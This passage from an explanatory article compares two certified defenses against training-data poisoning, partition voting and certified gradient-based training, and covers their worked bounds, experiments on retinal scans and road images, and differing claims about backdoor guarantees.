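If the attacker can make only limited changes to the data, training stays the same. If the attacker can insert any data, the trainer has to clip each example's gradient, because otherwise one example could make the interval that bounds a parameter infinitely wide. Suppose a batch has 6,000 examples, each with a gradient of 0.2 in some parameter, and clipping limits gradients to between −1 and 1. If the attacker replaces 60 of the examples, the average gradient lies between 0.188 and 0.208. With a step size of 0.05, the parameter's interval widens by 0.001. At the next step the clean gradients are uncertain too, because they depend on the parameters, so the widening compounds.

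The bound allows for the worst effect of poisoning on every parameter at once, although no actual set of examples could be the worst for all of them. The intervals also tend to widen exponentially with network depth. To keep the bounds useful, Sosnin and colleagues often had to use larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. On household electricity data, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units for a single pass, in batches of 10,000.

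For larger networks, they fine-tuned only the final, fully connected layers. In one test, a classifier of retinal scans learned to recognize an additional disease. Its guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's until about 600 of the 6,000 labels in each batch could be wrong. If an attacker could change only the images, by up to 2 percent of the pixel range, the guarantee fell to the same level at about 500 images per batch. In another test, they fine-tuned a network that predicts steering angles from road images.

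| | Partition voting | Certified gradient-based training |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | individual predictions | a range for every parameter, and from it limits on loss and predictions |
| How it counts poison | over the whole data set | per batch |
| Poison level in tests | 0.8% on MNIST, with about half of predictions certified | up to 10% of each batch when fine-tuning one layer |
| Number of models | up to 3000 | one |
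| Training time | 0.55 times that of one model, with 16 narrower models | 1.3 to 9.6 times as long per step |

The two methods count poison differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Sosnin and colleagues compared them on MNIST with flipped labels, and certified training never gave a stronger guarantee than voting. But it needs only one model and can analyze a training procedure already in use. They say it typically less than doubles training time, but in their own measurements each training step on the retinal scans took almost ten times as long.

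The two papers disagree about backdoors. Wang and Feizi write that voting protects against them, while Sosnin and colleagues write that partitioning methods cannot reason about them. For any given input, with or without a trigger, the voting certificate guarantees that a limited amount of poison cannot change the prediction. Parameter intervals let a defender bound the predictions over a whole set of triggers at once, which the voting certificate does not do. In the retinal test this bound was weak. Even without poisoned training data, changing each pixel by less than 1 percent of its range brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50 percent.
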